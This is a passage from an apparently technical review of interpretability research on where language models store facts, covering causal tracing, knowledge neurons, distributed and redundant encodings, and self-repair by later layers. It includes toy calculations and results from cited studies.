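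The next step is attribute extraction. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the last position holds a representation of the question, and attention uses it to obtain "Apple" from the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues converted each layer's attention output at the last position into token scores and checked whether the top token matched the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, it matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When they blocked attention to the subject's tokens, the attention match rate fell to 30.2%. Extraction also fell, by up to 50%, when they gave the attention layers subject vectors from early layers, before enrichment had finished.

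An attention head that extracts an attribute may also store part of the association in its weights. When extraction took place, the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average among the roughly 50,000 tokens scored from the subject's vector, but first in attention's output. The head might have selected the attribute from many already present in the vector, or supplied part of the association itself. To look for associations in the weights, Geva and colleagues computed which output tokens each head's weights associate with each input token. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose ten strongest associations for one of the subject's tokens included the right attribute. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network.

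These results weaken one of the reasons for accepting premise 2. Attention moves information between positions, but its weights can also store associations, so an effect in an MLP or in attention does not show whether that site stores information or passes it on. The results fit Meng and colleagues' proposal better than they fit the premise. Enrichment by MLPs at the last subject token is close to what Meng and colleagues described, although Geva and colleagues place much of it in lower layers and attribute some of the storage to attention.

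The evidence that MLPs store information is not conclusive either. Zeroing the early MLPs might have reduced enrichment because those MLPs add the attributes, or because later layers depend on their output to recognize the subject. Geva and colleagues also found that what the MLPs add to the stream promotes concepts related to the subject, which favours the first explanation. But their scores come from applying the output matrix to intermediate vectors, an approximation they consider less reliable in early layers. The measure also counts any word from paragraphs about the subject, so a high rate does not show that a particular fact is present. For the Indonesian president Sukarno, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

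### Separating the request from the answer

One way to test the roles of address and store is to change only the part of an activation that specifies which fact the prompt requests, and see whether the answer changes. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Parameters to Answers* with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?". They call the information that directs later layers to the relevant knowledge *routing*, and the knowledge that supports the answer *content*.

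Their most detailed experiment used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model, and examined the residual stream at the final input position. They first estimated which directions in the stream represent continents, using two countries each from Africa, Asia and Europe. This gave a two-dimensional content space. For a pair of countries such as Kenya and China, they then took the difference between the two questions' activations and removed the part in the content space. They also removed a direction associated with choosing between two records in a prompt. The remainder, scaled to length 1, was their candidate routing direction.

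Call this direction $r$, let $h$ be the activation for the Kenya question, and let $\alpha$ be its coordinate along $r$, measured from the midpoint between the two questions. The experimenters changed $h$ in two ways:

$$h_{\text{delete}} = h - \alpha r \qquad\qquad h_{\text{flip}} = h - 2\alpha r$$

Deleting moves the coordinate to the midpoint, so it no longer favours either country. Flipping moves it to the value it would have for the other country. The reported effect is how much more damage each change did, on average, than the most damaging of eight random changes of equal length.

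A small set of screening questions was used to choose layer 32 for the intervention and layer 36 for measuring continent content. The main test then used 24 new pairs of countries, with two wordings of the question for each country, for a total of 96 questions.

| Change at layer 32 | Outcome measured | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Lead of the correct continent over the paired one | 2.418 | 1.721 to 2.976 |
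| Flip | Lead of the correct continent over the paired one | 7.200 | 5.422 to 8.634 |
| Delete | Continent content at layer 36 | 1,102.517 | −62.431 to 2,133.854 |
| Flip | Continent content at layer 36 | 6,270.843 | 3,408.236 to 8,771.132 |

Effect sizes in the first two rows can't be compared with those in the last two, because the first two compare log probabilities, averaged over each answer's tokens, and the last two use squared distances in the content space. Deleting and flipping the direction both hurt the correct answer more than random changes did. Flipping clearly changed the continent content four layers later, but deletion may not have, since its interval includes zero. Wei and colleagues therefore conclude that the direction can steer later content, not that later content depends on it.

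After deletion, the model still scored the correct continent above the paired one on all 96 questions, and after a flip it did so on all but 15. Replacing the whole activation with the one from the other country's question reversed this ranking on all 96. That replacement is an ordinary activation patch, which transfers the request, the continent and everything else in the activation at once. It would give the largest effect of the three interventions but reveal the least about what the activation carried.

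The experiment also distinguishes where the request can be decoded from where the answer depends on it. The sign of the coordinate along $r$ identified the requested country on every test question at every layer, but changing the coordinate had a detectable effect on the answer only at layers 28 to 36.

Wei and colleagues have not established that they isolated an address. As they acknowledge, two dimensions fitted to six countries cannot capture everything the model represents about continents, so some of the answer may remain in the supposed routing direction. The timing makes this a serious possibility, because by layer 28 the activation was already closer to the correct continent than to the paired one on 96.9% of questions. A flip at layer 32 therefore acts on a network that has largely formed its answer, whereas a pure address should have its greatest effect before that.

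The results also vary with the model and the method of estimating the direction. Wei and colleagues gave Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 4 billion parameters prompts naming two countries, and estimated a single routing direction for all pairs. Deleting this direction did less damage in later layers than in earlier ones, while deleting the continent content still damaged the answer. But when they estimated a separate direction for each pair in Qwen, deleting it still did damage in the late layers, with an effect of about 3, whereas deleting the shared direction had no more effect there than the random controls. The pair-specific deletions were also about five times as long, so it is unclear whether direction or length made the difference. In Llama, routing had no effect over any sustained range of layers. Nearly all of this evidence concerns one relation, between countries and continents,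 and the full experiment with single-country questions covers only Qwen.

### Knowledge neurons and plural nouns

In 2022, Dai and colleagues made a narrower storage claim, proposing that a model stores a fact in a handful of "knowledge neurons" in its MLPs. Niu and colleagues tested this claim by applying Dai and colleagues' search method to grammar.

The search scores each neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its actual value, $\bar w$, and adding up the resulting changes in the answer's probability $P$:

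$$\alpha = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\gamma = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. A neuron's score is therefore the drop in probability that ablating it to zero would cause, apart from any error in computing the integral. The search finds neurons on which the answer depends, and calling them knowledge neurons assumes premise 2. Niu and colleagues also followed the practice of adjusting the selection threshold until between two and five neurons remained, so the small number is partly a product of the method.

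They applied the search to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". One neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another appeared for 93% of those paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Setting the first neuron to zero made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less probable and most singular ones more probable. By the measures used for facts, grammatical number was about as localized as facts, and in the same top layers.

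Unlike a fact such as the Space Needle's location, grammatical number is already in the prompt, in the ending of "horses". The network has to learn that plural nouns go with "those", but it doesn't have to supply the plurality. A neuron that responds in the same way across many nouns is more likely to carry or read out their number than to store something about each of them. Yet the search flags it just as it flags the neurons said to store facts. The neuron may store a rule of grammar, but the search would still have failed to distinguish a site that supplies an answer from one that responds to information in the prompt.

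Even so, zeroing the neurons changed probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the grammatical and ungrammatical word. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is not a plural form but often precedes plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words occur together. They also cite an evaluation on factual knowledge, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

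Niu and colleagues also traced grammatical prompts using Meng and colleagues' method. They no longer found separate early MLP and late attention sites, and the separation was also missing for many individual facts. They then tested whether ROME's edits carried over to reversed statements and synonyms. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Another edit changed the model's answer for who should treat a toothache to a lawyer, but its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. Edits that succeeded on 96% to 100% of the original prompts did much worse on both tests. Niu and colleagues conclude from this that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

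That conclusion depends partly on the standard one sets for knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the edits work in only one direction, and that the model stores a statement and its reverse separately. A memory keyed by names would also have separate entries for "toothache" and "tooth pain". These failures are evidence against the idea that an edit changes what the model believes about dentists, but they are compatible with a store that links particular strings of words. The grammar results are stronger evidence against inferring storage from effects, because they don't depend on any standard for knowledge.

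### Whether tracing claimed to find storage

A defender of causal tracing could accept all of this and reply that the method shows only where information is present during a run, not where it is stored. Hase and colleagues offer roughly this view as one interpretation of the mismatch between tracing and editing. On that view, the objection about relays and addresses does not count against the method, because it applies only to claims about storage.

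Meng and colleagues' own wording only partly supports this reply. Their paper opens with the question "Where does a large language model store its facts?" and introduces tracing as a way "to locate facts within the parameters" of a model. From the traces, they "posit a specific mechanism for storage of factual associations". They present this mechanism as a hypothesis, but the hypothesis is about storage. Hase and colleagues slip into the same usage when they plot where GPT-J *stores* 652 facts, according to tracing.

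The weaker claim, that tracing shows where the information is present, also needs care. A restored vector may contain the name of the city or only the identity of the tower, and tracing gives both the same score. If the tower's identity counts as information about the city because someone who knows the network's weights could work out the city from it, then the subject's embeddings count too. The information would then be present at the first layer, before any MLP has run.

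Meng and colleagues also found strong effects at the end of the prompt but never proposed that site as a store, so they did not treat every large effect as a sign of storage. They recognized that tracing, which implicated the MLPs in recall, left open how weights store facts, and they turned to ROME to confirm that the facts are "indeed stored in the MLP modules that output those states". The storage claim therefore depends heavily on ROME's edits, which in GPT-J succeeded almost equally well at layers with large and small tracing effects.

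## Distributed and redundant encoding

Premise 3 is that a fact is stored in one place, and that the size of an intervention effect therefore shows how much of the fact a site stores. Distributed and redundant encodings both break this premise. In a *distributed* encoding, many weights together store a fact that none of them stores alone. In a *redundant* encoding, two or more places store the fact, and each can supply it without the others.

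If two people each know half of the combination to a safe, the combination is distributed between them, and losing either person makes the safe impossible to open. If both know the whole combination, it is redundant, and either person can open the safe without the other. A network can combine the two, for instance by storing two copies of a fact, each spread over thousands of weights.

### Two facts in one matrix

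Meng and colleagues treated an MLP's second matrix as a memory in which the subject is the key and its properties are the value. The simplest memory of this kind is a linear associative memory, which multiplies each value by its key and adds up the results:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Each term $v_i k_i^{\top}$ is a full matrix. To look up fact $j$, the network multiplies $W$ by that fact's key:

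$$W k_j = \sum_i v_i \,(k_i^{\top} k_j)$$

If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, every term except $v_j$ vanishes, so the memory returns the right value even though all the facts share the same entries of $W$. This sharing is called superposition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes real MLP layers as fixed weights that encode facts by connecting some features directly to others.

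Two facts are enough to show the consequences. Let the Space Needle have the key (1, 1) and Seattle the value (1, −1), and let Miles Davis have the key (1, −1) and the trumpet the value (1, 1). Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Looking up the Space Needle gives (2, −2). An answer's score is the dot product of this output and the answer's value vector, so Seattle scores 4. The same calculation for Miles Davis gives the trumpet a score of 4. We assume other cities and other instruments always score 0.

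Setting either the weight 2 or the weight −2 to zero lowers both scores from 4 to 2. Setting both to zero erases both facts. No choice of weights to remove affects only one fact. To erase only the Space Needle's location, we must subtract that fact's matrix, which changes all four entries of $W$, including the two that were zero.

The same holds on average in a larger memory. If an experimenter removes each weight at random with probability $p$, the expected output for every key is $1-p$ times what it was. Removing a tenth of the weights this way reduces the output for every fact by about a tenth, so a small effect on one fact does not mean that the removed weights stored none of it.

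Premise 3 fails here for individual weights but holds for the whole matrix, so ablating the matrix correctly identifies where both facts are stored. How far a fact spreads across the weights depends on its key. If a subject activated just one MLP neuron, its key would have a single nonzero component, and the fact would occupy only one column of the matrix.

### Two stores and one relay

To show redundancy, we give the toy network a second store. Each store adds 6 to the answer margin, and both send their output through the same relay:

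$$m = -3 + 6 + 6 = 9$$

The right answer now has a probability of 0.9999. Ablating one store lowers the margin to 3 but reduces the probability by only 0.047, because the other store is enough for a confident answer. Ablating both stores, or the relay alone, lowers the margin to −3 and reduces the probability by 0.952. By this measure, the relay, which stores nothing, looks about twenty times as important as either store.

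If the experimenter instead starts from a run in which both stores are silent, restoring one of them raises the margin from −3 to 3 and the probability by 0.905. The same store thus has an effect of 0.047 or 0.905, depending on whether the patch silences or restores it.

Adding more copies makes each one look less important. With three stores, ablating one has an effect of about 0.0001, while ablating the relay still has an effect of 0.953. Copying a fact therefore shifts measured importance from the stores to whatever they share.

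Measuring the margin instead of the probability would remove the discrepancy in this network. Each store would then have an effect of 6 in both directions, and the relay would have an effect of 12. But this works only because the stores' outputs are added, and the outputs of other redundant sites may not be.

### AND, OR and ADDER arrangements

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways several components can feed into another. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER sums them. The table gives the changes in the probability of the right answer for two stores combined in each of these ways. Each store contributes 6, and an AND or OR gate passes on 6 in total.

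| Arrangement | Clean margin | Ablate one | Ablate both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | −0.905 | −0.905 | 0 | +0.905 |
| ADDER | 9 | −0.047 | −0.952 | +0.905 | +0.952 |
| OR | 3 | 0 | −0.905 | +0.905 | +0.905 |

Ablating one store in an OR arrangement has no effect, however it is measured, because the gate's output stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend restoration for finding the parts of an OR arrangement and ablation for those of an AND arrangement. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for methods that search a network for the connections behind a behaviour. Most of these methods damage a clean run, so they find every part of AND and ADDER gates but miss some or all of an OR gate.

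Chen and colleagues distinguish the gates by combining damage and restoration. A connection that shows up only under damage belongs to an AND gate, one that shows up only under restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one that shows up under both belongs to an ADDER. The method misclassifies some ADDER gates if one search is more sensitive than the other. The two-store network is an ADDER by definition, but an experimenter who ignored changes in probability below 0.1 would classify it as an OR gate.

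One could also ablate sites in combination, as researchers do when they analyse brain lesions that cover several regions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 48 MLP layers of GPT-2 XL form 1,128 pairs and about 280 trillion subsets. Even ablating every subset would not show whether two sites both work in a normal run or one takes over only after the other is damaged.

The original tracing results fit distribution across layers better than redundancy. If each middle MLP layer held a complete copy of the fact, restoring a single layer should have brought the answer back, but Meng and colleagues saw little effect until they restored several layers together. The layers may depend on one another, or each may add a little to a margin that is too low for small additions to change the probability much. In either case, the effect of restoring a single layer is a poor measure of that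 layer's share.

### Different subnetworks for the same facts

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-2 models for small sets of weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts and little else. They targeted groups of 11 to 40 statements, such as "A house is a building", and for each group trained a mask that switches individual weights in the upper half of the network on or off. They trained each mask to make the target facts improbable, preserve the model's handling of other facts and ordinary text, and remove few weights.

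The measure of damage was perplexity, which rises as the model gives the right word a lower probability. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to a probability of 1 in 100. For seven groups of facts in the smallest GPT-2, the masks removed 1.4% of the eligible weights on average and raised perplexity on the targeted facts by 591, from a starting value of 162. Removing the same number of weights at random raised it by 24. The masks hardly changed perplexity on other facts or on ordinary text.

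Repeating the search casts doubt on this apparent localization, because masks trained for the same facts from different random starting points shared only 3% to 4% of their weights. In a comparison on three groups of facts, removing one mask's weights raised perplexity on the targets by 379 on average, while removing the weights of three masks together raised it by 1,984. Removing only the weights that all three had in common raised it by 8.

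Therefore, no single mask identified the only place where a fact was stored. If each mask had covered a complete copy, removing one copy should have left the answers largely intact, but each removal did considerable damage. The results fit a distributed encoding better, in which removing any of many different sets of weights takes away enough of a fact to suppress it. This evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing a fact by removing weights does not show whether those weights could produce it on their own.

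Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks that removed whole neurons. These masks suppressed the target facts more strongly but damaged other facts, raising their perplexity by 22. The researchers suggest superposition as the reason. Individual weights may separate facts better than neurons do, though the two-fact matrix shows that a single weight can contribute to several facts at once.

### One fact in several question formats

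Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, argue that a model encodes the same fact separately for different kinds of question. They tested this by following facts through training and by searching for the parts of a trained model needed to answer each kind of question.

The training test used 230 facts and six formats: sentence completion, filling in a blank, open questions, multiple choice, choosing the incorrect option, and judging a statement true or false. It covered 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. A fact counted as learned in a format once the right answer's probability, adjusted for guessing and averaged over rewordings, exceeded 0.6. The model counted as competent in a format once it had learned at least 25% of the facts in that format.

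If all formats draw on one store, a fact the model knows in one format should be available in every other format in which the model is competent. Let $E(f,t)$ be the checkpoint at which fact $f$ appears in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ the first at which it appears in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the first at which the model is competent in $t$. The prediction is

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\ E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

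Of 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test the prediction, 47.9% violated it. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%. Changing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference in the smaller model, but the stricter threshold lowered the larger model's figure to 33.5%.

These failures are weaker evidence of separate stores than they seem. The definition of competence allows a model to fail on up to 75% of the facts in a format when it first becomes competent there. A single store could produce this pattern if it held some facts more strongly than others and some formats required stronger storage. Consistent with that account, facts learned in formats that require producing an answer appeared on time in other formats more often than facts learned by choosing among options. Elhelo and colleagues themselves suggest that choosing requires less knowledge.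 *The Future of Facts* (2026) also found that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training, in a consistent order across models.

A model can also store a fact but be unable to use it in a new format. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorized invented biographies with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact. After training on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost none about the other half. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that a similar failure can occur in very small networks, where stored facts can stay inaccessible if later training covers too few ways of expressing a relation.

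Elhelo and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. If some facts were simply stronger and some formats harder, the log probability of the right answer would be the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format. They tested this and found that it was not, with the interaction between fact and format explaining 23% of the variance in the final model. But log probabilities cannot exceed 0, and this limit can create an interaction by itself. Suppose a harder format lowers every margin by 6. A fact with a margin of 9 then loses 0.05 in log probability, while a fact with a margin of 3 loses 3.00.

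#### Separate parameters for separate formats

For the second test, Elhelo and colleagues adapted the mask search of Bayazit and colleagues to attention heads and MLP neurons in four OLMo and Gemma models. They dropped plain completion and added questions that chain two facts. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of components that met three conditions:

- Removing the set destroys the answer.
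- Copying the set's clean activations into a run where placeholder letters replace the subject brings the answer back.
- Neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

They found such sets throughout. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and changed accuracy elsewhere by at most 8%. Patching recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholders. For capitals and official languages in Gemma-2-27B, the drops ranged from 10% to 93%, and accuracy elsewhere changed by at most 2%.

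However, these sets came from a search for large intervention effects, so they may be routes to a shared store rather than separate stores. Suppose one store adds 6 to the margin in every format, but its output reaches the answer through a different relay for each combination of fact and format. Ablating the multiple-choice relay for one country would lower the margin on that question from 3 to −3 without affecting anything else. Copying the relay's clean activation into a run without the country's name would restore the margin to 3. A single store with selective relays would therefore meet all three conditions.

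Elhelo and colleagues offer two controls against such alternatives. First, to show that the sets are not artefacts of a flexible search, they evaluated them on wordings and facts that the search had not used. This shows that a set's effect is not tied to particular sentences, but not how many other sets would have done as well. Second, they allowed the sets for different formats to overlap, and found that the neurons overlapped by only 5%, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers. They leave to future work a comparison between repeated searches for the same fact in the same format. If those searches also overlapped by about 5%, the low overlap between formats could not be attributed to the difference in format. Bayazit and colleagues found 3% to 4% overlap between repeated searches, which makes this a serious possibility, though they masked individual weights in much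 smaller models.

The other control concerns routes directly. Ablating a read-out that served a whole format would harm every fact in that format, and ablating a shared store would harm the fact in every format. They observed neither effect, which rules out both explanations for the sets they found. That leaves a component specific to both the fact and the format. They argue that such a component already encodes which fact it serves, so it doesn't matter whether it is called storage or read-out. It does matter under the supply definition, because a relay can respond only to France without its weights supplying "Paris".

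The last experiment by Elhelo and colleagues shows most clearly that the facts are not found only in the sets. They removed the set for a fact and format, then let the model reason in writing before answering. For the countries of landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removal lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the most damaging set from a different format lowered direct accuracy by at most 8% and accuracy after reasoning by 11% to 31%. They conclude that written reasoning draws on the sets for several formats. Much of what ablation seemed to erase was still in the network, whether those sets store the facts or only route them.

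### Several paths through the layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for duplication across layers. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent the representation of "Angela Merkel" through only some of the layers. At the skipped layers, the rest of the network received activations from a run about someone with a different mother tongue, such as Bill Gates. They searched for a path, meaning a set of layers that still produced "German" but would fail to if any layer were removed from the set.

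In tests of 2,000 facts in each of two 8-billion-parameter models, paths averaged about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 and eight in Qwen3, counting the embedding, and many skipped at least one layer. For most facts, no single layer was enough, as one would expect if a fact is distributed over layers. When the search could also use deeper layers, it found a different path for the same fact in 80.1% of cases in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. The layers within a path are thus needed together, like the inputs of an AND gate, while any one of the alternative paths is enough, as with an OR gate.

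Different paths may still rely on the same store, because the alternative paths only had to be non-identical and two of them may share the layer that supplies the fact. Hochman and colleagues also note that a layer may be essential because it transforms the representation into a usable form. The paths also depend on the intervention. When the skipped layers received Merkel's own most recent representation instead of activations about someone else, the alternative paths in LLaMA ended about four layers later on average. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper paths in an ordinary run.

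The evidence for duplicate storage is more direct for facts that a model learns in later training. Elhelo and colleagues cite Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), who found that models store such facts redundantly across layers, in ways that support different kinds of two-step question. It is less clear that models store facts from their original training this way.

### Single neurons for well-known subjects

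The best evidence for compact storage comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026). For each of 200 popular subjects, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues searched seven models for the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the subject's name, whatever the prompt asked. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers.

They then reversed the sign of a neuron's activation and increased its size up to threefold. This is a harsher intervention than ablation because it writes the opposite of the neuron's usual output into the residual stream instead of just removing that output. For Barack Obama's neuron, it reduced a measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for such selective effects.

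The restoring experiment is more impressive. Yona and colleagues replaced the subject's name with "X", gave that position the average representation of many subjects, and activated the neuron for the missing subject. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer returned to its top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they used the average representation alone or another subject's neuron. The 63.3% is probably optimistic because they chose the best activation strength for each subject, from values up to 200 times the normal difference from the average. Even so, other subjects' neurons almost never worked, and adding four more neurons helped with only one subject.

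One neuron would probably not have this much control if the encoding were widely distributed. But the neuron appears to control the subject's identity, since it affects many different facts about the same subject. In the terms of the toy network, it is an address. Yona and colleagues similarly interpret it as an access point to factual circuits that are themselves distributed. Their results therefore support compact encoding of who or what a prompt is about, at least for famous subjects in one model. The effects were weaker and less consistent in other model families.

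Even neurons that seem to identify a single subject may be less specific. Yona and colleagues found that a subject's neuron often stayed the same across misspellings, abbreviations and translations of its name. But their list assigns the same neuron to Madrid and to the football club Atlético de Madrid, and both passed the test for selective effects. Troy and Helen of Troy also share a neuron. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where Yona and colleagues measured activations, so some of these neurons may respond to a word in the name, with later layers determining which subject the name refers to.

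## Self-repair by later layers

Ablating a site changes the input to later layers. If those layers respond by contributing more to the right answer, the answer changes less than it would have from the loss of the site alone. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single run and involves no learning. Self-repair is a problem for Premise 1, that an intervention effect shows what a site does in the undisturbed network, because the measured effect also includes the later layers' response to the damage.

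### Measuring the repair

A site's *direct effect* is its own contribution to the output score, leaving out whatever it changes in later layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare the change in this contribution with the change at the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right answer's logit after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated site's direct effect. If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

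In the toy network with one store, we can add a backup that outputs nothing while the store is active. Ablating the store removes its contribution of 6, but the backup then adds 4. The margin falls by 2, from 3 to 1, and the probability of the right answer falls from 0.953 to 0.731. Without the backup, the probability would have fallen to 0.047. The formula, applied to the margin, gives a self-repair of −2 − (−6) = 4.

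Redundancy can hide a loss even when later layers repair nothing. In the earlier network with two active stores, ablating one lowers the margin by the full 6, so the self-repair is 0.

A dormant backup is harder to find than a second active copy. Ablating it in a clean run has no effect, and neither does restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run, because it was dormant in the clean run too. Yet the backup still stores the information if its own weights supply the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network. The difference appears only after the experimenter removes the component the backup replaces.

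### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first clear case of self-repair came from a task that requires no stored fact. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, finishes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone. The right continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads in the later layers, which they called name movers, relay this name from the prompt by attending to it and copying it to the output.

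When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. They then selected the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the output, the backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these had closely resembled the name movers. The others had behaved in various ways, such as attending to both names equally.

Gong and colleagues measured this handover more closely on the same task. Removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact run, the margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85. The ordinary ablation therefore showed only a third of this loss. Even 0.85 may be too low, because the backups'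 contribution had risen by 1.11, but freezing them lowered the margin by only about half that much. Other components presumably compensated for the rest.

Some of the repair comes from heads that normally work against the answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that one such head, 10.7, lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it suppresses a repeat of "love", which makes "war" more likely. If an ablation removes the prediction of the repeated word, the head has nothing to suppress. The paper calculated each head's share of the repair by dividing the change in its contribution after the ablation by the total change across all later heads. Head 10.7 and a similar head accounted for 39% of the repair in the name task.

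When a later head suppresses a store's output, ablation can measure the store's net contribution more accurately than the direct effect does. Suppose a store adds 9 to the margin and a later head responds by subtracting 3. Ablating the store removes both contributions, so the margin falls by 6. The formula gives a self-repair of 3, but the store's net contribution in the intact network is 6, which the direct effect of 9 overstates.

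### Factual recall in Chinchilla 7B

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested for self-repair during factual recall in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn at the last token, using activations from 15 other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect with its *total effect*, the change in the output when the later layers run as usual on the altered input.

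For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. This is unexpected, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after an ablation.

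Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when a middle layer was ablated. The response of later layers was most predictable when attention layer 23 was ablated, where a linear fit to that layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the response at this depth came from MLPs that suppressed the answer less, while attention contributed more when earlier layers were ablated. The repair was incomplete on average for every ablated layer past layer 13.

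These ablations were done at the end of the prompt, but Meng and colleagues had placed the store in MLPs at the last subject token. An MLP there has no direct effect on the answer, because its output can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. If ablating it lowers the right answer's logit by 2, the formula gives a self-repair of −2, even if a backup kept the logit from falling by 6. The formula therefore cannot measure how well later layers compensate for the loss of such a store.

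### Individual heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and both factual prompts and the name task are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of the open model Pythia-1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, ablation changed the correct token's logit less than the head's direct effect would predict. The same was true in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, mainly in later layers.

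For a single head, the repair ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's entire direct effect on others, so removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction. Some heads with substantial direct effects showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the result of ablation. No fixed correction, such as multiplying every ablation effect by three, would recover the direct effects.

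#### Rescaling by LayerNorm

Repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. Attention and the MLP run in parallel there, so only the final LayerNorm comes between the head and the computation of the output scores. LayerNorm divides the residual stream vector by a factor proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens this vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes larger.

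Let $S$ be the factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it. For a head in the last layer of such a model, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the gain from enlarging the existing logit, and the second is the rescaled loss of the head's contribution. If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets nearly two fifths of the loss without any other component responding to it.

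Rushing and Nanda estimate that, in many layers, rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and limited the restored share on each token to between 0% and 100% because extreme values otherwise made the average uninterpretable. They therefore treat 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

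#### Repair by a few neurons

Self-repair also comes partly from MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's contribution, because they cancel less when the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B and looked at the tokens where it had mattered most. On more than 40% of those tokens, a single one of the final layer's 11,008 MLP neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

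The neurons responsible for the repair change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that largely cancelled out, so the few large contributors do not fully explain the repair.

### Measurements on newer models

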